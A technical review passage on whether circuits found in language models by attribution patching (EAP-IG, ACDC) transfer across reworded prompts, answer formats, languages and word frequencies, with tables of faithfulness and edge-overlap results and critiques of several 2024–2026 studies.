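A researcher can test whether a circuit survives a change to the prompt in two ways. One is to repeat the search on the changed prompts and count how many edges the new circuit shares with the old one. The other is to keep the old circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces on the changed prompts. The results can disagree, and the second test is closer to what people usually mean when they say a circuit generalises. In tests within English, circuits mostly survive rewording. They do worse when letters replace names, when the question is about a different item in a list, or when the model has to answer in a different format.

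### 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks. Seven were for IOI, five for addition and three for completing a repeated sequence of names. The other 17 were for entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model completes a sentence about one of the boxes. For example, if the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They paired variants that differed in one respect, such as the phrasing, the number of people or objects, or whether the people have names or letters. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from the variants it was paired with. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,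 each tested only on tasks it could do.

A circuit counted as transferring to a target variant if its score there matched that of the circuit found on the variant itself, to within the noise in the scores. The noise was estimated by resampling the test prompts and recording how far apart two scores for the same circuit could be. For example, one entity-binding circuit scored 0.92 on a variant whose own circuit scored 0.98. This counted as a failure because the gap of 0.06 was slightly larger than the noise.

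| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. The counts also don't show how badly a transfer failed. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the 14 circuits still had a median faithfulness of about 0.75 when tested on the other setting, and only one scored below 0.5. The criterion also counts overshooting as success. A circuit found in Qwen on lists of eight objects had a faithfulness of 1.98 on lists of two, nearly double the effect it was meant to reproduce. It still passed because the circuit found on lists of two scored lower, at 1.11.

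Rai and colleagues suggest that when only one of two circuits transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. But one search may simply have found a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on active IOI prompts that mention the subject first scored 0.85 on passive prompts, while the passive prompts' own circuit scored 0.52. The noise estimate doesn't cover differences between searches, because it resamples the test prompts without repeating the search. The individual scores are therefore more informative than the number of passes and failures.

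### Rewording the question

Addition circuits transferred best. In Llama, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each of three English phrasings, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" and "Question: How much is 20 plus 40? Answer:". Each circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on all three phrasings. A circuit found on bare sums like "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on the first of these phrasings. The circuit found on that phrasing scored 0.90 on bare sums, compared with 0.93 for the bare-sum circuit. The two addition pairs that counted as transferring in only one direction missed transferring in both by 0.03 or less.

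Yet the circuits for bare sums and for the English phrasing had an edge overlap of only 0.35. Two IOI circuits in the same model, one for names and one for letters, had a slightly higher overlap of 0.38, but neither transferred. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Edge overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another variant.

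These circuits may have transferred partly because they were large. In a model with about a million edges, the top 5% is about 50,000 edges, so the circuit can include many parts that the original prompts hardly need. A much smaller circuit would be a harder test of transfer. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* argues that how consistently a model reuses a circuit across inputs can predict how well it generalises.

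Rewording also did limited damage to the circuits that language models use to grade text. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate texts from 1 to 5, for instance on how grammatical a sentence was or how similar two sentences were. They searched for circuits with position-aware EAP, then repeated the search after rewording the instruction. For example, "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." In another version, they also renamed the labels that introduce each text, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" and "Premise:" to "Statement A:".

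For comparison, they split the original prompts in half at random and searched for a circuit using each half. The table shows the overlap between the top 100 edges of the resulting circuits.

| Model and task | Two halves of the same prompts | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
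| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one statement follows from another | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one statement follows from another | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This roughly holds for Qwen, but in Gemma, rewording lowered the overlap more than resampling did on two of the three tasks. The comparison also makes rewording look somewhat less disruptive than it is, because each half of the resampled data contains fewer prompts, which makes the search less stable. Renaming the labels lowered the overlap further in every row. The model needs these labels to distinguish the texts, so renaming them may change more of the computation than rephrasing the request. But these results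 only measure how many edges the circuits share, and the addition results show that circuits with a low overlap can still perform each other's function.

### Order and position

How well an IOI circuit works on prompts with the names reversed can depend on which order it was found on. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on prompts that begin "When Mary and John" scored only 0.52 on prompts that begin "When John and Mary", where the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85. In the opposite direction, the "John and Mary" circuit scored 0.55 on "Mary and John" prompts, almost as high as the 0.59 for their own circuit. Rai and colleagues also tested GPT-2 by patching every edge exactly, without a gradient estimate, and found the same asymmetry. The "Mary and John" circuit scored 0.54 on the reversed prompts, against 0.94 for their own circuit, while the "John and Mary" circuit scored 0.93 against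 0.87. The effect was much smaller in the two larger models. In Llama, for instance, the "Mary and John" circuit scored 0.85 on "John and Mary" prompts, against 0.99 for their own circuit.

Position matters more in entity binding. Rai and colleagues used lists of eight objects in eight boxes and varied only which object they asked about. The table gives faithfulness in Qwen.

| Object asked about | Circuit found on the 1st | Circuit found on the 8th | That position's own circuit |
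| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3rd | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5th | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8th | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On questions about the last object, the circuit found on the first object scores 0.27, while the circuit found on the last object scores 0.93. (The paper's text also gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on first-object questions, but the full results give 0.80.) The model itself handles changes of position well, answering between 96% and 99% of questions correctly at the first, fourth and seventh positions, the three for which Rai and colleagues report its accuracy.

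The score of the circuit found on the first object declines slowly up to the seventh object, then collapses at the eighth and last. In Llama, the score for the same kind of circuit falls from 0.97 to 0.76 over the first seven positions, then to 0.52 at the eighth. Edge overlap in Qwen instead falls steadily, from 0.60–0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions to 0.41 between those for the first and last.

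The last object is mentioned just before the question, so the model may have an additional way of finding it. That would explain why most circuits found at earlier positions do badly on the last object, while the circuit found on the last object works at almost every other position. Testing only the first and second positions would not have revealed the problem.

### Letters for names

Neither circuit transferred in seven pairs, and three of these came from replacing the names in IOI with letters, so that Mary and John became "Person X" and "Person Y". This was the only change for which transfer failed in both directions in all three models. The figures in brackets are the scores of the circuits found on the target prompts.

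| Model | Name circuit on letter prompts | Letter circuit on name prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |

Exact patching in GPT-2 gave similar results (0.62 against 0.90, and 0.65 against 0.94), so the gradient method didn't cause the failure there. The models answered nearly all the letter prompts correctly, and the rule of choosing whoever is mentioned once still works.

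However, this change alters several things at once. Each person is now two words, one of which is the same for everybody, and the prompt ends in "Person" instead of "to". At the end of the prompt, the model therefore has to predict a letter, where previously it had to predict that a name came next. These results show that the circuits don't transfer, but not which of these differences is responsible.

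Earlier tests of IOI were more reassuring. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the prompt, and their search recovered every head of the published circuit, with some additional edges. Rai and colleagues used a stricter test. Their circuits had to contain the right connections as well as the right heads, and had to reproduce the model's preference without a new search. The same heads may well take part in both the name and letter versions of the task even though the circuits don't transfer.

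### A different kind of answer

A model that grades text can also give contradictory judgments when the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues searched for a circuit in each format to see where the two circuits diverge.

The rating and yes/no circuits shared components in the middle and later layers, and each also had components of its own. Of the 17 heads Feldhus and colleagues analysed for judging grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three were in both circuits, nine were only in the rating circuit and five were only in the yes/no circuit. They propose that the shared part forms the judgement, while the rest turns it into a number or a word.

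To test this, they recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt whose correct rating was 5 and inserted them into a yes/no prompt whose correct answer was "No". If these components carry the judgement in both formats, the model's answer should change to "Yes".

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transplant changed at least 99% of answers on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. In the other four models, however, it changed at least half of the answers in only three of the 19 combinations of model and task tested. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, it changed the answer on 97% of the sentence-similarity prompts but on none of the grammar prompts.

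Transplanting in the opposite direction, from a yes/no prompt into a rating prompt, seldom changed the rating the model chose. It often raised the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, but for grammar in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered that average from 2.29 to 1.65.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the format-specific components, which may not be able to use activations from the other format. They support this with separate experiments in which moving the activations along a single direction still changed the output. They also acknowledge that the shared components may represent the judgement differently in the two formats. Under either explanation, finding the same components in both circuits didn't guarantee that their activations were interchangeable.

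### Two results on subject–verb agreement

Studies disagree most about subject–verb agreement. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts drawn from many templates. They sized the circuits to keep the average faithfulness error below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

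They scored the edges with CEAP, their modification of EAP-IG, which makes circuits more stable from one sample of prompts to another. In one of their examples, the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one has three equal steps, in which an activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The output follows the activation one for one in the first and last steps, but doesn't respond in the middle one, so the activation's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the movement in its own step and gets 2/3. If another branch has a true effect of 1, EAP-IG will rank the two in the wrong order.

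CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, but its greater stability makes it less likely that the split between templates is just noise.

The templates differ in more than wording, however. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with a noun near the start. In "The teachers the parent", which could continue "knows are kind", the next verb has to agree with the last word, so the model doesn't need to carry the noun's number from an earlier position. This difference could explain at least part of the split, because attention heads that move information between positions matter in the first case and may be unnecessary in the second.

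Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of these two prompts, which had an edge overlap of 0.13. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right form of the verb 0.12 more probability than the wrong form. The prompt's own circuit gave the right form 0.07 more, but the circuit from the senators prompt gave it 0.22 less. On the senators prompt, the circuit from the teachers prompt still favoured the right form, by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. They chose this single pair as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often using another prompt's circuit reverses the answer.

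In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a subject-verb agreement circuit that transfers well. They studied Pythia-1B on sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is" to agree with "key", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Their circuit has one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the last word before the verb, and the head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) from the first position to the second.

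To measure how necessary the circuit was, they replaced its activations with averages and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared. To measure whether it was sufficient, they inserted activations from a matching sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number ("The keys to the cabinet") and recorded how far the preference moved towards the other verb. They had used only sentences with a prepositional phrase like "to the cabinet" to find the circuit.

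| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase (original template) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause in which the noun is the subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause in which the noun is the object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia sentences are useful because they don't follow a template. Yao and colleagues took 80 of them, such as one beginning "The budget of the film", and wrote a counterpart to each by hand, changing singular to plural or plural to singular. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, and activations from one template could usually control the verb in another. But the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb, and activations from the simplest sentences had little effect in the others.

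These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different prompts, models and tests. Wu and colleagues included prompts where the deciding noun comes last, while Yao and colleagues mainly used sentences where the model has to carry the noun's number across a phrase or clause. A faithfulness test disrupts everything outside the circuit, so a borrowed circuit has to perform the task alone. Yao and colleagues intervened only on the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which makes it easier for a partial circuit to do well. They don't regard theirs as complete, and mention another head that carries some of the same information. Their results show that one main route serves several kinds of sentence, but not that it is enough by itself in any of them.

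### Can a task have a complete circuit?

Wu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their results, that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". They argue that a task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates, so if a model uses different circuits for different templates, a researcher can never be sure of having found them all. In practice, an intervention on a circuit could change the model's behaviour as intended on the tested templates but do something else on an untested one.

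This would follow if new templates kept requiring new circuits, but the experiments don't show that. In GPT-2 small, many agreement templates fell into two groups, and an unlimited number of templates could still rely on a small number of circuits. The addition results also show that a circuit can transfer even when overlap is low. The practical worry needs much less evidence, because an intervention that backfires on one untested template is enough to cause trouble. The senators example shows that this can happen.

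Wu and colleagues also asked whether a different kind of training would make a model use the same circuit for every template. They tested models that other researchers had trained on code with most weights fixed at zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python.

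A sparse model's circuits were no more consistent between templates than those of an ordinary model with a similar test loss. For circuits with about 5% of the edges, the overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one for quotation marks, and 0.39 in both for "else" and "elif". Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between circuits for different tasks. With fewer weights available, a model may have to reuse the same parts for several purposes, so more overlap between templates doesn't necessarily mean that it has found one general method.

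Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task by the model's behaviour, as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would prevent researchers from treating different computations as one. Each task would also have a single circuit by definition, so the interesting question would become how many of these tasks make up what people call subject–verb agreement. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to decide which templates share a circuit.

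### Grouping prompts before the search

One response is to look for different mechanisms before averaging the scores. Rai and colleagues showed why this is needed by mixing two tasks, addition and boxes, and recovering one circuit that was faithful to both. They tried ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and every circuit from an equal mixture scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI, while the circuit from a mixture of the two scored 0.63 on both tasks.

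The mixture didn't have to be equal, either. In GPT-2, once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit did 88% as well on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. But mixing tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes in Llama scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

Their proposed remedy is called data-driven circuit discovery. It sorts the prompts into groups that seem to use similar mechanisms, then runs an ordinary search on each group. The version they tested works as follows:

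1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marked edges to 20 numbers, using principal component analysis.
4. Group prompts whose numbers are similar, using k-means clustering.
5. Find a circuit for each group and test it on held-out prompts from all of them.

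The method separated different tasks well. In GPT-2, it sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. Random groups of the same prompts produced circuits that worked on both tasks, so the separation came from how the method grouped the prompts, not just from splitting the data.

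Differences within a task were harder to find. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, the method put 100% of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant. Random assignment would give 50%. But different wordings could produce different scores without a different mechanism, so the circuits are better evidence. Different circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven when prompts were grouped at random. For pairs where at least one circuit had transferred, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

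The researchers also had to tell the method how many variants there were, because its automatic rule split these smaller datasets into too many groups. Someone studying a new task wouldn't know that number. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

Franco and colleagues reached a similar position on IOI by tracing the signals that direct each head's attention. They found that different templates led to different circuits, but that prompts could be grouped into families with similar circuits. They propose describing a representative circuit for each family, which is more specific than a single IOI circuit but avoids explaining every prompt separately.

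## Do circuits carry over from one language to another?

Circuits partly carry over from one language to another. In the multilingual models studied so far, some of the heads and directions that carry a grammatical property, such as number, work in several languages, while parts near the input and output tend to differ. The best evidence concerns grammar in models with fewer than ten billion parameters. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that relatively few studies test whether a mechanism found in one language keeps its causal role in another.

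### What translation changes

Translating a prompt can change its tokens, word order and script while keeping its meaning, whereas rewording it in English keeps the script and most of the grammar. In German, "I know that she saw it" becomes "Ich weiß, dass sie es sah", with the verb "sah" ("saw") at the end, so a component that relies on the verb's position may stop working.

Tokenizers also introduce differences. The Spanish forms "meto" and "metes" ("I put", "you put") split into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", which differ only in the last token. But "conozco" and "conoces" ("I know", "you know") split into "con" + "oz" + "co" and "con" + "oces", which have different numbers of tokens. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* had to leave out verbs like "conocer" for this reason.

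*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) warns that question sets translated from English contain translation artefacts and wrong labels. A circuit may then seem to fail in Italian because the Italian question is faulty.

### English with Chinese, and English with Spanish

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared how BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, performs IOI in English and Chinese. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task, so part of the similarity comes from heads that often make large contributions regardless of the task. They measured these correlations without intervening on the model, but then used path patching and found heads with mostly the same roles in both languages.

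Researchers also found similar IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and in a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. Instead of negative name movers, the Chinese model had a head that lowers the logit of the repeated name. The models share no weights, so similar circuits can arise without any shared mechanism. To show sharing within one model, researchers have to find that the same components perform the same function in both languages.

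On the past-tense task, ablations separated shared parts from English-only ones. Removing three heads that copy the verb lowered the right verb's rank by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Removing the feed-forward blocks in the last few layers cut the share of English prompts on which the right verb ranked first from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, which has no past-tense ending to add, the share started much lower but barely changed, from 25% to 24%.

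Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B. Patching identified the same attention head in layer 13 as the most important in both English and Spanish. The head's output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responds to this signal, promoting plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

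They then added the direction found on English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting the direction caused the opposite switch. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention flipped the verb completely only for plural subjects. A later MLP block contributed more in Spanish than in English, and some of its neurons were specific to languages other than English.

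### Borrowing a direction from another language

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to fifteen languages. It covered four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and three constructions: subject–verb number agreement, agreement between a name and a later "he" or "she", and questions such as "I know what she saw", where the verb's object has moved forward. Not every language has all three constructions.

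For each construction and language, they used distributed alignment search to learn one direction at each layer and position. Patching along the English direction, from "The men near the cabinet" into "The man near the cabinet", should turn "is" into "are". They then tested that direction in the other languages with

patched = b + ((s − b) · a) a,

where a is the direction learned in English, of length 1, and b and s are activations from a matched pair in, say, Italian ("L'uomo" and "Gli uomini"). Only the direction comes from English, which avoids the mismatch that Long warned of in copying activations between languages.

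The score, called the odds, compares how much the patch raises the new answer with how much it lowers the old one. In all four models, directions transferred between languages significantly better than in two controls. One control paired the sentences with unrelated answers such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied the direction to a different construction. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't account for all of it.

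Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The table shows how much the best score across layers falls when syntactic distance increases by one standard deviation, with the range over three sentence positions. Some languages are "hubs", which both give and receive a lot of transfer. The other columns show how strongly being a hub correlates with similarity to the other languages and with the amount of training data in mGPT, one of the models.

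| Construction | Fall in odds score | Hub and similarity | Hub and training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number agreement | 0.43–0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.32–0.50 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Moved object | 0.54–1.04 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that similarity matters more than training data. The 0.72 correlation for pronoun gender makes this less clear, and each correlation is calculated from only 7 to 13 languages. Language family predicted transfer poorly, since languages from the same family often had quite different patterns of transfer.

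A direction might transfer between languages merely because it links translated words, such as "is" and "è". To test this, Boguraev and colleagues replaced the answers with others that follow the same rule, such as "has" and "have". Number agreement still transferred significantly better than the control with unrelated answers, but for moved objects the difference was not significant at most positions. The evidence for an abstract mechanism is therefore stronger for number agreement. Even there, finding a direction that controls the verb in two languages doesn't show which heads write it or which neurons read it.

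### The same heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* patched each attention head in turn in six models, using prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. It then correlated the heads' effects between languages within each model.

Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the correlation averaged 0.59, ranging from about 0.50 for "we" against "they" to 0.69 for one direction of "I" against "you". In all six models, English was more similar to these languages in the third person singular, where its own verb changes. When a head was important in two languages, it also divided its attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in much the same way in both.

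The maps record only the size of each effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish but suppresses it in Finnish would count as similar. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), a study of translation, kept the sign of each effect. It found that an important head nearly always worked in the same direction across language pairs, either promoting or suppressing the correct translation. The average effect was 3.0 times that of a control in a Llama model and 2.5 times in Aya.

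Both studies intervene within each language and then compare the results. This is stronger evidence than similar activations, because the interventions show that the heads affect the model's output in each language. They don't show that what a head writes in one language would work in another, which the experiments with borrowed directions test.

### A shared middle with separate ends

Several of these results suggest the same layout: early parts handle the words of a particular language, middle parts are shared by many languages, and late parts produce the right words. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined this layout layer by layer in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLP blocks and breaks their computation into features. Most features are inactive on any given token, and each can write to its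 own layer and all later ones.

The researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. They then scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p log p / log 5,

where p is the share of its active sequences that come from each language. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in a 4-layer model, where all layers scored about the same.

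These scores measure which features are active, not what they do. In the late layers, Harrasse and colleagues also switched off the features specific to one language and inserted those of another, taken from a translated prompt. This moved the right word in the second language much higher in the model's ranking, though it usually took further adjustments to reach first place. The study provides less causal evidence for the shared features in the middle layers than for the language-specific features in the late layers.

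Researchers also disagree about whether the shared part is based on English. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues describe models that answer factual questions in other languages through an English-centred mechanism and then translate the answer into the language of the question. But when Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without any English, its middle layers were just as multilingual. A shared part can therefore form without English, though it may come to be based on English in models trained mostly on English.

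### The same heads with a wrong answer

A model can use the same heads in two languages and still fail in one. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model correctly answered "Washington" in English but answered "Toronto" in Italian.

They ranked the heads on 100 questions per language, using a gradient estimate of patching. English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic shared 70% of their top ten heads. Removing the top 40 heads reduced accuracy from 87% to nearly zero, while removing random heads had almost no effect. On the Anna Faris question, one shared head attended to information about America when the question was in English but to information about Canada when it was in Italian.

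Sun and colleagues then amplified the neurons for America tenfold on the Italian question and suppressed those for Canada, and the answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the model has the knowledge but can't access it in Italian. The experiment supports this for only half of the question. It shows that the model can get from America to Washington in Italian, but because the intervention supplies the country, it doesn't test whether the model can get from Anna Faris to America.

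They also tried to repair the fault by retraining only the top 40 heads on Japanese questions. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, with gains in languages not used for retraining. But retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it to 17.6%, about two thirds of the same gain. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the fault was in the top heads.

### Similar features that were not interchangeable

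Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested directly whether making features more similar across languages makes them easier to exchange. They used school maths problems that a model had solved in all six languages studied. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. For each layer, they trained an ordinary autoencoder and another with an added reward for giving similar features to the same problem in every language.

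They then took the features active in both of two languages, replaced their values in one language with their values in the other, and measured the KL divergence in the model's next-token predictions per feature swapped. If the second autoencoder's features were more truly shared, these swaps should have changed the predictions less.

| Model | Gain in similarity | Layers where swaps did less damage |
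| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.14–0.23 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.04–0.32 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | up to 0.67 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25–0.41 | 0 of 16 |

Similarity is measured with centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations. In a fifth model, Phi-3-mini, the swaps improved mainly in the first six layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its swaps did more damage in most layers. In Gemma, the two languages already shared 87–96% of their active features, and making them more similar increased the damage in every layer.

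Gemma's features may still be useful across languages, since these results only compare two autoencoders. In 86% of the control comparisons, values from the same problem in another language did less damage than values from a different problem. But predicting from similarity alone would have given the wrong result for Gemma at all 16 layers.

### Why an identical subgraph is too much to ask

If the ends of a circuit depend on the language, a test that requires the same subgraph in every language will reject mechanisms that are largely shared. Suppose an English circuit and a Spanish circuit have 100 edges each. They share the 60 edges in the middle, and each has 40 of its own for reading words and producing verbs. Their edge overlap is 60 / 140 = 0.43, about what Rai and colleagues found for English circuits that didn't transfer in either direction.

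Testing the parts of a circuit separately, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ablations, is more informative. The shared part should have the same effect in each language, and the language-specific parts should matter only where the grammar requires them. Long's acceptance rule, which treats languages as settings, allows such language-specific parts.

The usual faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside a circuit and scores what remains, could mislead here too. If the layout described above is right, a complete English circuit could score badly on Spanish sentences even if the two languages fully shared the middle of the circuit, because the ablation would disrupt the neurons that produce Spanish verbs. The agreement studies didn't run this test across languages.

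## If two settings yield different circuits, does the model work differently in them?

When a search returns different edges for two settings, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the search may have chosen differently among edges that can serve the same function. Counting shared edges can't distinguish these cases. Testing each circuit in the other setting is much more informative, although it can miss some real differences.

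### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues wanted to change the setting without changing the task's rule, so they varied how common the words are. In their task, the model reads five unrelated words, then a sixth, then ten more as a distraction, and then the first five again. It should then predict the sixth word by finding the earlier run of five and copying the word that followed it. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with other words, so there is nothing to match.

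They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, with the lowest band centred on about 2 occurrences per million tokens and the highest on about 100. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. For each condition, they generated three fresh datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 across five Pythia models. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band. The smallest got only 30–67% right, so its results are less reliable.

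| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own band | Circuit accuracy, other bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in all five models. So word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but the effect is small. In the 1.4B model, the overlap is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 56% and 54% of their edges. Most of the disagreement between bands also appears when the search runs twice on the same band.

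A researcher who extracted one circuit per band would have seen only the 0.366, and could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised for their settings but perform the same function in all of them. Circuits look more specialised as models get larger. In the 70M model, 74% of a circuit's edges appear in the circuits for all five conditions, compared with 27% in the 1.4B model. The larger model's circuits still work across bands.

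### What the extra edges do

To test the edges themselves, Makou and colleagues started from a universal core, the edges that appear in all five conditions. They then added edges from one band's circuit and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain elsewhere:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band

Transfer efficiency is the accuracy the added edges gain on other bands divided by the accuracy they gain on their own. It would be near 0 if the edges helped only their own band and 1 if they helped every band equally. In the 1.4B model, the core alone gets about 12% of prompts right. The added edges raise accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the transfer efficiency is 73.3 / 75.6 = 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 1 point. Across the five models,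 transfer efficiency ranges from 81% in the smallest to 97% in the largest.

Makou and colleagues say the added edges were found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuits, so the calculation probably included every edge outside the core. If so, transfer efficiency is mostly another way of expressing the accuracies in the table, where a circuit loses two or three points when applied to another band.

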